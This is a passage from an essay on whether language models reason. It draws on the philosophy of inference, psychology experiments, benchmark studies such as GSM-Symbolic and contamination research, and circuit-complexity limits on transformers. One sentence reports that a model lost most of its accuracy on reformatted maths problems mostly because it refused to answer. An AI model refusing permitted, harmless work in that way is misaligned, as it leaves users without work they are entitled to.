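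At some point, a reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion without first adding a statement that the move is allowed. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference differs from a premise. The Logic Theorist kept its axioms in memory as expressions, but its methods for using them were instructions in the program. If Newell, Shaw and Simon had stored those methods only as more expressions, the program would have had a longer list of expressions and no way to use them. Locke saw the same problem two centuries before Carroll when he insisted that the mind perceive each link directly.

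The regress defeats the demand that each step rest on a further explicit step, but it doesn't damage the weaker, formal version of the search definition, in which the transitions act as rules. It also makes the brick-and-wall reply less attractive. When a chain of ten steps is good reasoning, it is good because the reasoner got each step right, and getting one step right looks like the same achievement on a smaller scale.

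### What makes a single step an inference?

If one step can be enough, something other than length has to separate inference from association. Philosophers begin with the distinction between implication and inference, which Gilbert Harman emphasised in *Change in View* (1986). Implication is a relation between statements. "It rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" imply "the streets are wet", whether or not anybody thinks about them. Inference is something a person does with beliefs, and implication alone doesn't settle what the person should do. If the woman looks out of the window and sees dry streets, she would do better to give up a premise than to accept the conclusion.

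In *What is inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian tries to say what a person does when inferring. Under his Taking Condition, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The rain example is his. He points out that it fits neither half of a popular division in psychology, between automatic, unconscious thinking and slow, effortful thinking. The woman is aware of her premises and conclusion, but the step takes her almost no effort.

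Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, gives an example of what the condition excludes. Whenever a depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", he next thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he isn't inferring one from the other. He doesn't treat the fun as a reason to believe in the suffering, so nobody could fault him for a bad inference. Ten such associations in a row would still not be reasoning, even if each one depended on the last. By this test, the rain inference does count as reasoning, although it takes only one step.

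Boghossian also explains why longer deductions need steps. He takes Fermat's Last Theorem to follow from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but a person who went straight from the axioms to the theorem would have no good reason to believe it. Each step has to be short enough for the thinker to see that the conclusion follows. The number of steps a deduction needs therefore depends on who is making it, and an expert may justifiably make in one step an inference that a beginner must break into six. This seems to explain the role of intermediate steps better than a fixed minimum does.

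The Taking Condition has a regress problem of its own. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, it looks just like the Tortoise's statement C. Boghossian divides the worry into two questions. The first is how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion without already having inferred that they do. He answers that in basic cases this comes from intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be. The second is how the taking then guides the thinker to the conclusion without another inference. He compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to use a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The player acts on this general intention without working out each time what it requires.

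Critics mostly object that the taking condition asks too much of ordinary thinkers. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily get by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. In one of Boghossian's own examples, Jack is playing hide and seek and sees Jill's bicycle against a tree. He reasons that she wouldn't have left it there if she were behind that tree, so he looks elsewhere. A small child can do this, perhaps without being able to think about premises and support. Boghossian replies that in quick inferences the taking is tacit, much as people follow rules and long-term plans without having them in mind. That may be true, but it is very hard to check for a state that the thinker can't report and perhaps can't even express as a thought.

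Wright (2012) would also drop the condition. He notes a different problem with defining inference as coming to judge that something is true, which is that people often infer from suppositions, and even from statements they think false, to see what would follow. The case splits described earlier depend on this, because a reasoner can suppose a to derive g without believing either. Boghossian's later paper allows for inference from suppositions by describing inference as movement between beliefs or suppositions.

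Boghossian excludes all machines from inference, however they get their answers. He is interested in the kind of inference for which one can hold the thinker responsible, and he says that people hold a machine's designers or users responsible instead. His criterion therefore can't distinguish a program that deduces from one that only recalls. The example of the depressive is more useful here because it distinguishes two processes that both depend on content, without counting steps.

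### Do people search when they deduce?

According to psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's influential theory of mental models, people deduce by searching for counterexamples rather than by applying rules of logic to sentences. They imagine a situation in which the premises are true, read off a conclusion, and then look for another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If they can't find one, they accept the conclusion.

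Suppose no painters are swimmers, and all swimmers are cyclists. People are likely to imagine a group of painters separate from a group who both swim and cycle, and to conclude that no painters are cyclists. If they then search for a counterexample, they should think of a painter who cycles but doesn't swim. Both premises are still true with this painter included, so the conclusion doesn't follow. It does follow that some cyclists are not painters, provided there are any swimmers. By contrast, if all painters are swimmers and all swimmers are cyclists, the obvious conclusion that all painters are cyclists holds in every situation that fits the premises.

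This is search in the narrower sense, since the reasoner tries alternatives and gives up conclusions that fail. It differs from the search that Nwadike and colleagues describe, which moves along a chain of concepts from whales to kidneys. Here the reasoner tests possible situations and stops after failing to find a counterexample. If the theory were correct, even a short deduction would include a search, because the reasoner would have to check that no counterexample exists.

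In 1999, Stephen Newstead, Simon Handley and Elizabeth Buck tested whether people look for these alternatives. In the first of their four experiments, they asked people solving syllogisms which other conclusions they had considered. In the other three, they asked people to draw diagrams that fitted the premises. The theory predicts that people will produce more alternatives when a syllogism requires more than one model. People did not do so in any of the experiments, and those who produced more models were no more accurate overall. Reports and drawings may miss things that people imagine only briefly, so the experiments don't rule out that people sometimes look for counterexamples, but they make it doubtful that people do so routinely.

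Wim De Neys and his colleagues have studied this question by limiting the time people have to reason. In a typical two-response study, people answer a logic problem before a short deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. The problems set logic against belief. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. Bence Bago and De Neys reported in 2017 that most of the people who gave the logical answer in the end had already given it before the deadline. On an older view, these people would have started with the believable answer and corrected it by thinking.

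This finding fits Boghossian's remark that an easy inference comes almost at once. The deduction may still have taken several steps, since a person can do several things in a few seconds without noticing them. The ability may also have been slow at first. Someone who has met many arguments of the same form may have had something like the practice that Descartes recommended, and now sees answers they once had to work out.

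### Deduction without language

The word "explicit" suggests steps that someone could put into sentences. If deduction depended on sentences, the brain's language areas should carry it out, and people who have lost their language should be bad at logic. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*.

For the first, they scanned 29 adults with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They located each person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. Then 23 of the participants judged whether short arguments were valid. The easy arguments used modus ponens and the hard ones modus tollens. Half contained real words ("If the block is large") and half contained nonsense ("If the tep is ag"). Seventeen participants also worked out rules that transformed lists of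 numbers, and 17 looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns.

| Comparison | Extra response in the language areas (% signal change) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Hard against easy arguments | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Finding a rule against applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

People were slower and less accurate on the hard arguments. Their language areas did not respond more to these arguments, but certain frontal and parietal areas did. These regions lay outside both the language areas and the "multiple demand" network, which responds to many kinds of effortful thinking and did respond to the number rules and the patterns. Kean and colleagues note that the theory of mental models predicts activity in areas for imagery and working memory. The lack of a response in the multiple demand network is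 therefore weak evidence against that theory, though arguments this short may not put much load on memory.

Subtracting brain activity during the easy arguments from activity during the hard ones removes whatever both require. The language areas were very active during both, since people had to read the arguments. So although the scans show that the added difficulty of modus tollens engages other areas, they can't rule out that language contributes to a single modus ponens.

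To test the second prediction, Kean and colleagues studied two men, aged 78 and 50, with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both scored at or near chance on tests of grammar and had trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The older man still found 19 of 25 number rules and the younger 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of people their age without brain damage. On a test of completing visual patterns, they got 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

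These scores are striking, but neither man took a purely deductive test. Finding number rules is mostly induction (drawing a general rule from examples), and completing patterns mixes induction with deduction. Kean and colleagues list nonverbal tests of pure deduction as future work. Both men had also learned to reason before they lost language, so the results don't show whether a person could learn to reason without it.

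Nwadike and colleagues make a related point with the example of Stephen Hawking, who could not speak for much of his life but could reason as well as ever. The two patients are better evidence, because Hawking had lost his speech but not his language. Together with the scans, the patients make it unlikely that adult deduction has to be carried out in sentences. Kean and colleagues suggest that words, digits and diagrams can still help by storing intermediate results outside the head. Written steps would then help with Descartes's worry that a long chain of reasoning is hard to hold in memory.

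### When a search is not a deduction

Even if every long deduction involves a search, a search need not be a deduction. Nwadike and colleagues give looking for a file on a computer as an example of search. Suppose someone wants last year's tax return. She opens the documents folder, sees a folder called "Money", opens that, finds one called "Tax", opens it, and stops when she sees the file. Each move, and her decision to stop, depends on what the previous move turned up. This fits the formal definition, but she found the file by seeing it, without deducing where it was.

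The same problem arises with memory, which the definition was supposed to exclude. Someone trying to recall an actor's name may think of a film, then of the rest of the cast, then of another film, until the name comes back. This is remembering, but it is also a search with intermediate steps and a test for stopping. Nwadike and colleagues can answer that they call these cases search and not reasoning, since their definition of reasoning also requires a connection between concepts. But they don't say what kind of connection, and the films do connect the actor's face with the name.

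In the lookup, the folders led her to the file, but they are not her reason for believing that it is there. If she had opened "Tax" by accident, she would know just as well where the file was. In the river example, the steps are the reason for believing the conclusion. Without the fact that the Regnitz flows into the Main, nothing on the list supports the conclusion that water from the Pegnitz reaches the North Sea, even if the solver states it. A deduction needs steps that lead to the conclusion and also support it strongly enough that it must be true if the premises are.

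Nwadike and colleagues do ask for something like this, but separately from their definition of reasoning. They call a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the domain and agree with one another and with the conclusion. Keeping validity out of the definition allows it to cover bad reasoning. A student who argues from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained" has made a mistake in deduction, but it would be odd to say that she wasn't reasoning. The definition would exclude her if it required every step to be valid, but if it required only a search, it would also include the woman looking for her tax return.

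Boghossian's condition separates the two cases, because the student wrongly takes her premises to support her conclusion, while the woman doesn't take the folders to support anything. Locke's account also separates them, since it requires a mind both to find the intermediate ideas and to judge whether they connect, and a person can fail at either. The search definition describes the finding in detail but barely covers the judging, which is all that a one-step deduction involves.

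## How does search differ from pattern completion?

Pattern completion means producing an output by learned association with similar inputs, without working through intermediate steps. Training on next-token prediction should make language models good at it. Nwadike and colleagues want tests of reasoning to exclude pattern completion. They divide the ways of reaching a correct answer into memorization, comprehension and reasoning.

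### A test question for each category

They use "memorization" to mean reproducing a previously seen sequence of tokens nearly word for word. Their main example comes from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The task is to name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and the right option is "appeal to ignorance". They say that a person who had never met the term typically couldn't derive it from the question. That would be true without the options, but "ignorance" is close enough in meaning to "lack of evidence" that a sensible guesser has a good chance of picking it.

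Comprehension, or learned association, still works when somebody rewords the question. In one example from the CommonsenseQA dataset, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right answer, "populated areas". "Pattern completion" is a clearer name for this than "comprehension", which usually means understanding and so implies more than association.

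The paper's example of reasoning is a question about early schooling from the LogiQA dataset. A study finds that a special programme for children aged three to five helps them at school later, and someone concludes that a similar programme would help all children. The correct option is that the researchers unknowingly included many children who had already had some other education. To see why this weakens the argument, one has to ask what else could have caused the children's later success. Another option is that a national programme would cost public money, which may be true but is irrelevant to whether the programme works.

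Nwadike and colleagues sorted these questions by reading them. They didn't test whether any model answered the MMLU question from memory or the LogiQA question by search, and some of their sorting is hard to defend. They list ReClor, a dataset of questions about arguments, among the benchmarks that require multi-step search. But the only ReClor question they print is an example of comprehension. In it, a patient dismisses pharmacists' case against letting doctors sell medicine on the grounds that pharmacists profit from selling it. The solver has to choose the option that describes how the patient argues. This task is much like the LogiQA question, so it is unclear why the LogiQA question would need a search and this one only an association.

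Another question comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. It asks for a man who, according to Kurt Vonnegut, looks like a porcupine in all the pictures, and whose name is two words starting with the same letter. The answer is Saint Sebastian, whom painters show full of arrows. Nwadike and colleagues classify the art history question from this exam as comprehension in their main text, but list this one under memorization in their appendix. Yet someone could also solve it by thinking of arrows as something that might look like quills, remembering a saint who was shot with them, and checking his initials. That would fit their definition of reasoning, which is a chain of intermediate concepts with a test for stopping.

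ReClor's double appearance isn't a contradiction, because a dataset can contain several kinds of question. But the category describes how a particular system answers a question, not the question itself. How the system answers depends on what it has seen before, as with the two students and the whale's kidneys.

### How contamination removes the need for steps

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or many questions like them, in a model's training data. If the training data contain the test question itself, the model may recall the answer. Nwadike and colleagues also discuss a milder case, in which the model has seen many questions of the same type. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain kind may have to work through the fourth, but they suggest that after 10,000 it may answer the next one by something like muscle memory.

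They offer this as an intuition, but some experimental evidence on it now exists. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. All the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers filter their training data for test questions, but the filters mostly compare strings of words. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found, no single filter caught more than 6.5%.

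They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of problems that require piecing together clues from a story. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. When only 4 training examples in 10,000 were duplicates, roughly the rate they estimate for real training data, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR questions made almost no difference.

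Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow. This comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored 28% on those puzzles, when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can barely do a task may not show a small improvement in a related skill. The gains on MuSR are more informative because they show that a model can do much better on unseen questions just by practising on others from the same test.

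The training examples included step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The practice may therefore have taught Olmo 3 a procedure that works only on MuSR stories, rather than replacing steps with association. Such a narrow procedure can still be a search, just as a solver for river lists searches even though it can't solve equations. Contamination makes a high score poor evidence of reasoning in general, even if the model is searching.

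### What should change when the question changes

Changing the questions on a test might separate search from pattern completion if the score on a fixed test can't. One problem that Nwadike and colleagues use as an example of reasoning involves a 60-foot dolphin with sixteen 12-inch remoras (fish that cling to larger animals) attached to it. A quarter of the remoras leave, and the task is to find the combined length of the rest as a percentage of the dolphin's length. The twelve remaining remoras have a combined length of 144 inches, or 12 feet, which is 20% of 60 feet.

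A tester could make the dolphin 50 feet long and give it twenty 6-inch remoras, half of which leave, so the answer becomes 10%. The tester could also add a step, such as three more remoras arriving later, or an irrelevant detail, such as four of the remoras being striped.

| Change | What one would expect from search | What one would expect from pattern completion |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Little change, if the arithmetic is no harder | Lower accuracy on less familiar versions |
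| More steps | More work, with a gradual fall in accuracy | A sharp fall beyond the lengths seen in training |
| An irrelevant detail | The system leaves the detail out | The system tends to use it, since most numbers in school problems matter |

These are only tendencies. A search that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete ten steps correctly about 90% of the time and fifty steps about 60% of the time. So a fall in accuracy on long problems isn't enough to show that a system doesn't search. The evidence has to include how accuracy falls as problems get longer. A searching system can also misread the question and count the striped remoras twice, and pattern completion can pass all three tests if the training data are varied enough.

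Testers can reduce this last problem by generating questions that are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. *iGSM* is a program that writes school maths problems with a chosen number of steps. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), iGSM's creators estimate that it can produce more than 90 trillion different solution structures, not counting changes to names and numbers. Researchers can train a model from scratch on short problems and test it on longer ones, knowing exactly what was in its training data.

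### GSM-Symbolic and the models of 2026

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals. Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65% for some models. The researchers concluded that the models were probably copying patterns of reasoning from their training data instead of reasoning.

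Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of names and numbers on 20 of the original models, all with downloadable weights. Using a method that allows each problem to have its own difficulty, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought made no real difference. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. One model, phi-2, did as well on the variants as on the originals when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had set the problems up correctly and then miscalculated.

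This undermines the general conclusion from 2024, but it doesn't show that the 12 other models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of two or three points could easily fail to reach significance. In a larger test, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated the templates into 14 other languages and tested newer open-weight models. Accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants than on the originals, and more accurate models did not show a smaller gap. The gap was 5.5 points in Russian but only 1.7 in English, where the confidence interval (−0.6 to 4.0) includes zero. If models did better on the originals because they remembered the text, one would expect the largest gap in English, the language in which GSM8K was published and has been copied most. The results give no sign of this, though the interval for English is wide.

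The strongest models of 2026 have little trouble with these variants. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 got 96.8% of them right, and 94.3% of a harder set in which each problem has an extra clause that affects the answer. Other scores in the experiment look doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on the harder set (85.5%) than on the ordinary variants (75.7%), and Gemini 3 got only 26.4% on the ordinary variants when set to think as little as possible. Since these models do far more difficult mathematics elsewhere, the most likely explanation is a problem with how they presented their answers or how the experiment collected them.

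Ni also tested Gemini 3 on basic number tasks, such as arithmetic and comparing decimals, with short and long numbers. With minimal thinking, its accuracy fell from 92.5% on short numbers to 63.4% on long ones. With extended thinking, which used about 21 times as many tokens, it scored 86.4% on short numbers and 85.0% on long ones. Extended thinking nearly eliminated the drop for longer numbers, as one would expect if the model was carrying out a procedure. It also made the model slightly worse on short numbers, where it already had a good shortcut.

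Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy because it makes the question longer or because of its content. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the two effects by adding neutral filler to GSM-Symbolic problems. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so extra length alone has little effect. If a misleading detail of similar length lowers accuracy a lot, the model is probably using that detail in the calculation.

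Much stranger changes still hurt many models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. For example, they reversed the order of a problem's words or alternated its words with those of another problem. In nearly every case they told the model exactly how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two of the open-weight models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer.

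The open-weight results do not prove that the models rely on pattern completion, although Golikov and colleagues say that these models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. Many of the disguises break words into single characters, and language models read text in larger pieces, so a model could fail to recover the question before it even tries to solve it. Ordinary typing errors cause a similar difficulty. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard slips lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4's thinking mode by 14.7 points on average, a larger drop than in any other leading system tested. We can learn little from either result about what a model does once it has read the problem correctly.

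The evidence from changing names and numbers in problems no longer supports the claim that the strongest models depend on familiar wording. It doesn't establish that they search, either. By 2026, GSM-Symbolic was two years old and widely copied, so a model may have learned its 100 templates.

### Recognition in chess

Research on chess suggests that skilled problem solvers use both search and pattern completion. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed roughly 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others.

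The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon argued that he saw familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw single ones. They estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such groups, and proposed that recognizing one brings good moves to mind, so that he can ignore most legal moves. This would explain how grandmasters play so well while examining so few branches. But their experiments tested memory for positions, so the link from recognition to good moves was partly a conjecture.

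Recognition doesn't replace all of the search. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters make more and bigger mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, so they must be doing something useful with the extra time. In the terms of Newell and Simon, recognition supplies a better generator, and the player still has to test what it proposes. (Neural networks can also play strong chess without an explicit search program, but whether they look ahead internally is a separate question.)

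As chess players improve, they rely more on recognition and less on calculation. If reasoning requires search, a master therefore reasons less on the easier positions than a club player who has to calculate. This is awkward, but one can accept it, as Descartes did when he told readers to practise a deduction until the steps disappeared.

### Traces as paths through short contexts

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that the two are ends of a spectrum. According to the paper, the difference depends on how much of the earlier text a model needs to predict the next token. The model can learn to reason step by step if a short stretch of recent text is enough, but it has to rely on recognising overall patterns if it needs most of what came before.

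Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1, and the next token depends only on the last four. If the last four are 0110 and the model writes 1, the last four become 1101. This process can be drawn as a graph in which each four-token context is a point and each permitted next token is an arrow from one point to another. A trace is a path along the arrows from a starting context to one that gives the answer. Mathematicians call the full graph a de Bruijn graph. Nadgir and colleagues use the part without loops, so every path ends.

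A few arrows, or possible steps between states, can form a huge number of paths. Suppose a problem's solution passes through twenty states, each with two possible versions, and either version can lead to either version of the next state. This gives four arrows between each state and the next, or 19 × 4 = 76 in total, but 2^20, or 1,048,576, different paths. Four well-chosen traces are enough to include every arrow, and a model that has learned the arrows from them could in principle produce any of the other million or so paths. If each step depended on the whole history instead, the model would have to learn about two million separate branches.

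Nadgir and colleagues prove a general result about how many traces a model needs to see. They call a path covered if each of its arrows appears in at least one training trace. If one picks training traces at random from all the paths, then

expected number of traces needed to cover a fraction 1 − ε of the paths ≤ |E| / ε

where |E| is the number of arrows. In the example, covering 95% of the paths takes at most 76/0.05 = 1,520 random traces. They also prove that, for a family of these graphs, short traces can include every arrow even though the longest paths are far longer. This would explain how a model could learn from short problems and then solve long ones.

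The theorems describe what the training traces contain, but a network might still fail to learn it, so Nadgir and colleagues trained small networks on artificial traces. The number of traces the networks needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows, in line with the theory. Some networks learned more than 95% of the paths after seeing about one in 100 billion of them. A path counted as learned if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely, which is a fairly lenient threshold. The networks needed many more examples when the researchers disguised the same paths by relabelling the tokens differently in different parts of the trace, so the advantage also depended on the structure being visible in the text.

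### Restating the equation

To test the idea on a more natural task, Nadgir and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. In some training traces, each operation was followed by the equation it produced. "Subtract 10 from both sides" led to −4(2x + 13) = −132, then dividing by −4 led to 2x + 13 = 33, and so on to x = 10. Other traces listed the operations but restated the equation less often or not at all. The model can work out the next step from the last line if that line gives the current equation. Otherwise, it has to combine the original equation with every operation since.

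| What the training traces contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 56.4% |
| Operations, with the equation never restated | 58.7% |
| Operations, with the equation restated after each one | 97.3% |

Writing the operations alone was hardly better than writing nothing. The result was nearly identical when Nadgir and colleagues gave each model the same total number of training tokens, so the extra length of the restated traces doesn't explain the difference. They found the same pattern with questions about who knows what in a story. A model that tracked each character's beliefs after every event scored 86.6%, while one that retold the events and the changes they made, without the full state, scored 43.8%.

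The models that restated the equation every time also had steps that matched their answers. Without interference, they never reached a correct answer through wrong steps. Among models that never restated it, 16.6% of correct answers came with wrong steps.

But the step-by-step models were more fragile. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it later. With a 20% chance of replacement at each operation, the model that always restated the equation got 333 problems right, and the one that never did got 473. An error in a restated equation tended to carry through to the end, while the other model could ignore its own steps and guess the answer from the original equation.

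This complicates the usual idea that a system that reasons should be robust, because if the answer depends on the steps, damaging the steps should damage the answer. The model that never restated the equation was robust partly because its answer depended so little on its steps. Still, a good solver should be able to recover from an unnecessary "add 5", and the step-by-step model often didn't. It may have learned to continue only from the kinds of equation that usually appear in a solution. Its accuracy also fell on problems longer than about 12 operations, the longest in its training data, though the theory allows for much better results on long problems.

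### How much of its own trace does a model need?

Larger models don't restate everything so neatly, so Nadgir and colleagues tested two of them, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, by limiting their context to the question and the most recent part of their own trace. When that part was about a tenth as long as the average trace, both models kept roughly 90% of their normal accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the larger model kept 80% and the smaller one 65%.

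Accuracy depended on the recent text. Given only the most recent 70 tokens, Qwen3-14B kept three quarters of its normal accuracy on GSM8K. Given 70 tokens picked at random from its earlier trace, it got nothing right. The percentages for GPQA-Diamond are less impressive than they look, because the questions are multiple choice and guessing alone would give 25%.

These results fit a process that moves from state to state, but they don't show that the process is a search. Someone reciting the alphabet needs only the last letter to produce the next one, but isn't searching. In a search, the next step has to depend on recent results and also help to reach the goal. A search with backtracking may need a note of a failed attempt from thousands of tokens ago, so a process could depend on a long stretch of text and still be a search. The spectrum that Nadgir and colleagues describe measures how far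 back a model has to look, which often goes together with the difference between search and pattern completion but isn't the same thing.

The three categories of Nwadike and colleagues obscure the fact that a model can search while choosing each step by pattern completion. For example, it can recognise that 2x + 13 = 33 calls for subtracting 13. The sequence as a whole is still a search, because each step works on the result of the last and the model stops when it has x alone. Asking whether a model searches or completes patterns can therefore be misleading unless the question specifies a single step or the whole solution.

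### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, also places reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, he called their process "approximate retrieval". On this hypothesis, a model has been trained on a vast number of written solutions and answers by combining pieces that resemble them. The chain of thought helps by making useful pieces more likely to come up, much as mumbling related words can help a person remember something. It needn't describe the process that produces the answer, or even make sense. Kambhampati thinks that models improve fastest in mathematics and programming because computers can check the results, so developers can reward the pieces that work.

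Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. He also thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing how they do it. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning, and this standard has the advantage of being testable.

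Approximate retrieval is hard to test until someone specifies how large the retrieved pieces are. If a model retrieves whole solutions and adjusts the details, it isn't searching, and it should fail on problems that need a new combination of steps. The unit distance result, which Kambhampati doesn't dispute, is evidence against this version because there was no solution to retrieve. But if a model retrieves one step at a time, each suited to the current state, and stops when it reaches the goal, then it is searching by Nwadike and colleagues' definition, and the two accounts describe the same process.

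The intermediate version of pattern completion, in which models retrieve familiar sequences of several steps, is the one worth testing. If it is right, then among problems with the same number of steps, a model should do worse on those whose sequences are less like anything in its training data, even if every step is familiar. If models have instead learned to search, accuracy should depend mainly on the number and difficulty of the steps. Nadgir and colleagues used artificial traces to show that a network can recombine familiar steps into sequences it has never seen. In training experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues found that close relatives of a test question help a good deal where merely similar text does not, which is easier to explain if models retrieve larger pieces.

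Neither experiment varied the number of steps and the familiarity of the sequence separately on realistic problems. Researchers could do this with a model such as Olmo 3, whose training data they can examine. They could remove particular sequences from the data, keep other examples that contain each step, retrain the model, and test whether it can still combine the steps.

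## Can a model search without writing out its steps?

Nwadike and colleagues allow for a search that runs entirely inside a network. A long search has a large serial depth, meaning that many of its operations must run in sequence because each needs the previous result. A network can run such a search internally only if it can perform all those operations before it produces a token.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions and updates its own list of numbers. A model with 60 layers makes 60 rounds of updates. A longer question gives each layer more to do in parallel but adds no rounds. To get more rounds, the model has to write a token, which then becomes part of the input for another pass through the layers.

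### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits. A Boolean circuit consists of gates such as AND, OR and NOT, wired together without loops. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware. Three classes of circuit matter here, all with size polynomial in the input length n.

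| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of what it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs per gate | constant | adding two numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | counting, multiplying, sorting |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs per gate | proportional to log n | evaluating any Boolean formula |

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a forward pass over n positions lies in TC0 if the number of layers is fixed and the network stores each number with about log n bits. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that log n bits are enough to average over n positions accurately and therefore to count, which is what a majority gate does. If the number of bits is constant, the forward pass falls to AC0, which can't even compute parity (whether a string of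 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s).

Writing out steps raises the limit on what a transformer can compute. In a second paper from 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a slightly modified transformer that writes t(n) tokens before answering can simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer needs the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape. It adds up the moves so far to find that position, then retrieves the last symbol the machine wrote there. If the machine hasn't been there before, the transformer reads the symbol from the original input. All of this takes a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass is enough for each step.

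The number of written steps has to grow fast enough with the length of the input. According to *LED* (2026), about log n steps leave the model inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with polynomially many steps, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems are about what a network can do with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a proof by Kraus and colleagues that limits what transformers can learn. If a transformer has a finite vocabulary and encodes position in a standard way, the only problems it can learn to solve with a chain of thought, and still solve on longer inputs, are in TC0. A model could therefore have room in its trace for a long search and still fail to learn one that works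 at every length.

### Sixteen links in four rounds

Many chains of sixteen steps need fewer than sixteen layers, because their links can combine in pairs. If A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C, and this combined link has the same form as the original ones.

| Round | Links remaining | Steps that each link spans |
|---|---|---|
| start | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
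| 4 | 1 | 16 |

The pairs in each round don't depend on each other, so a network can combine them at the same time. A chain of a thousand links takes ten rounds.

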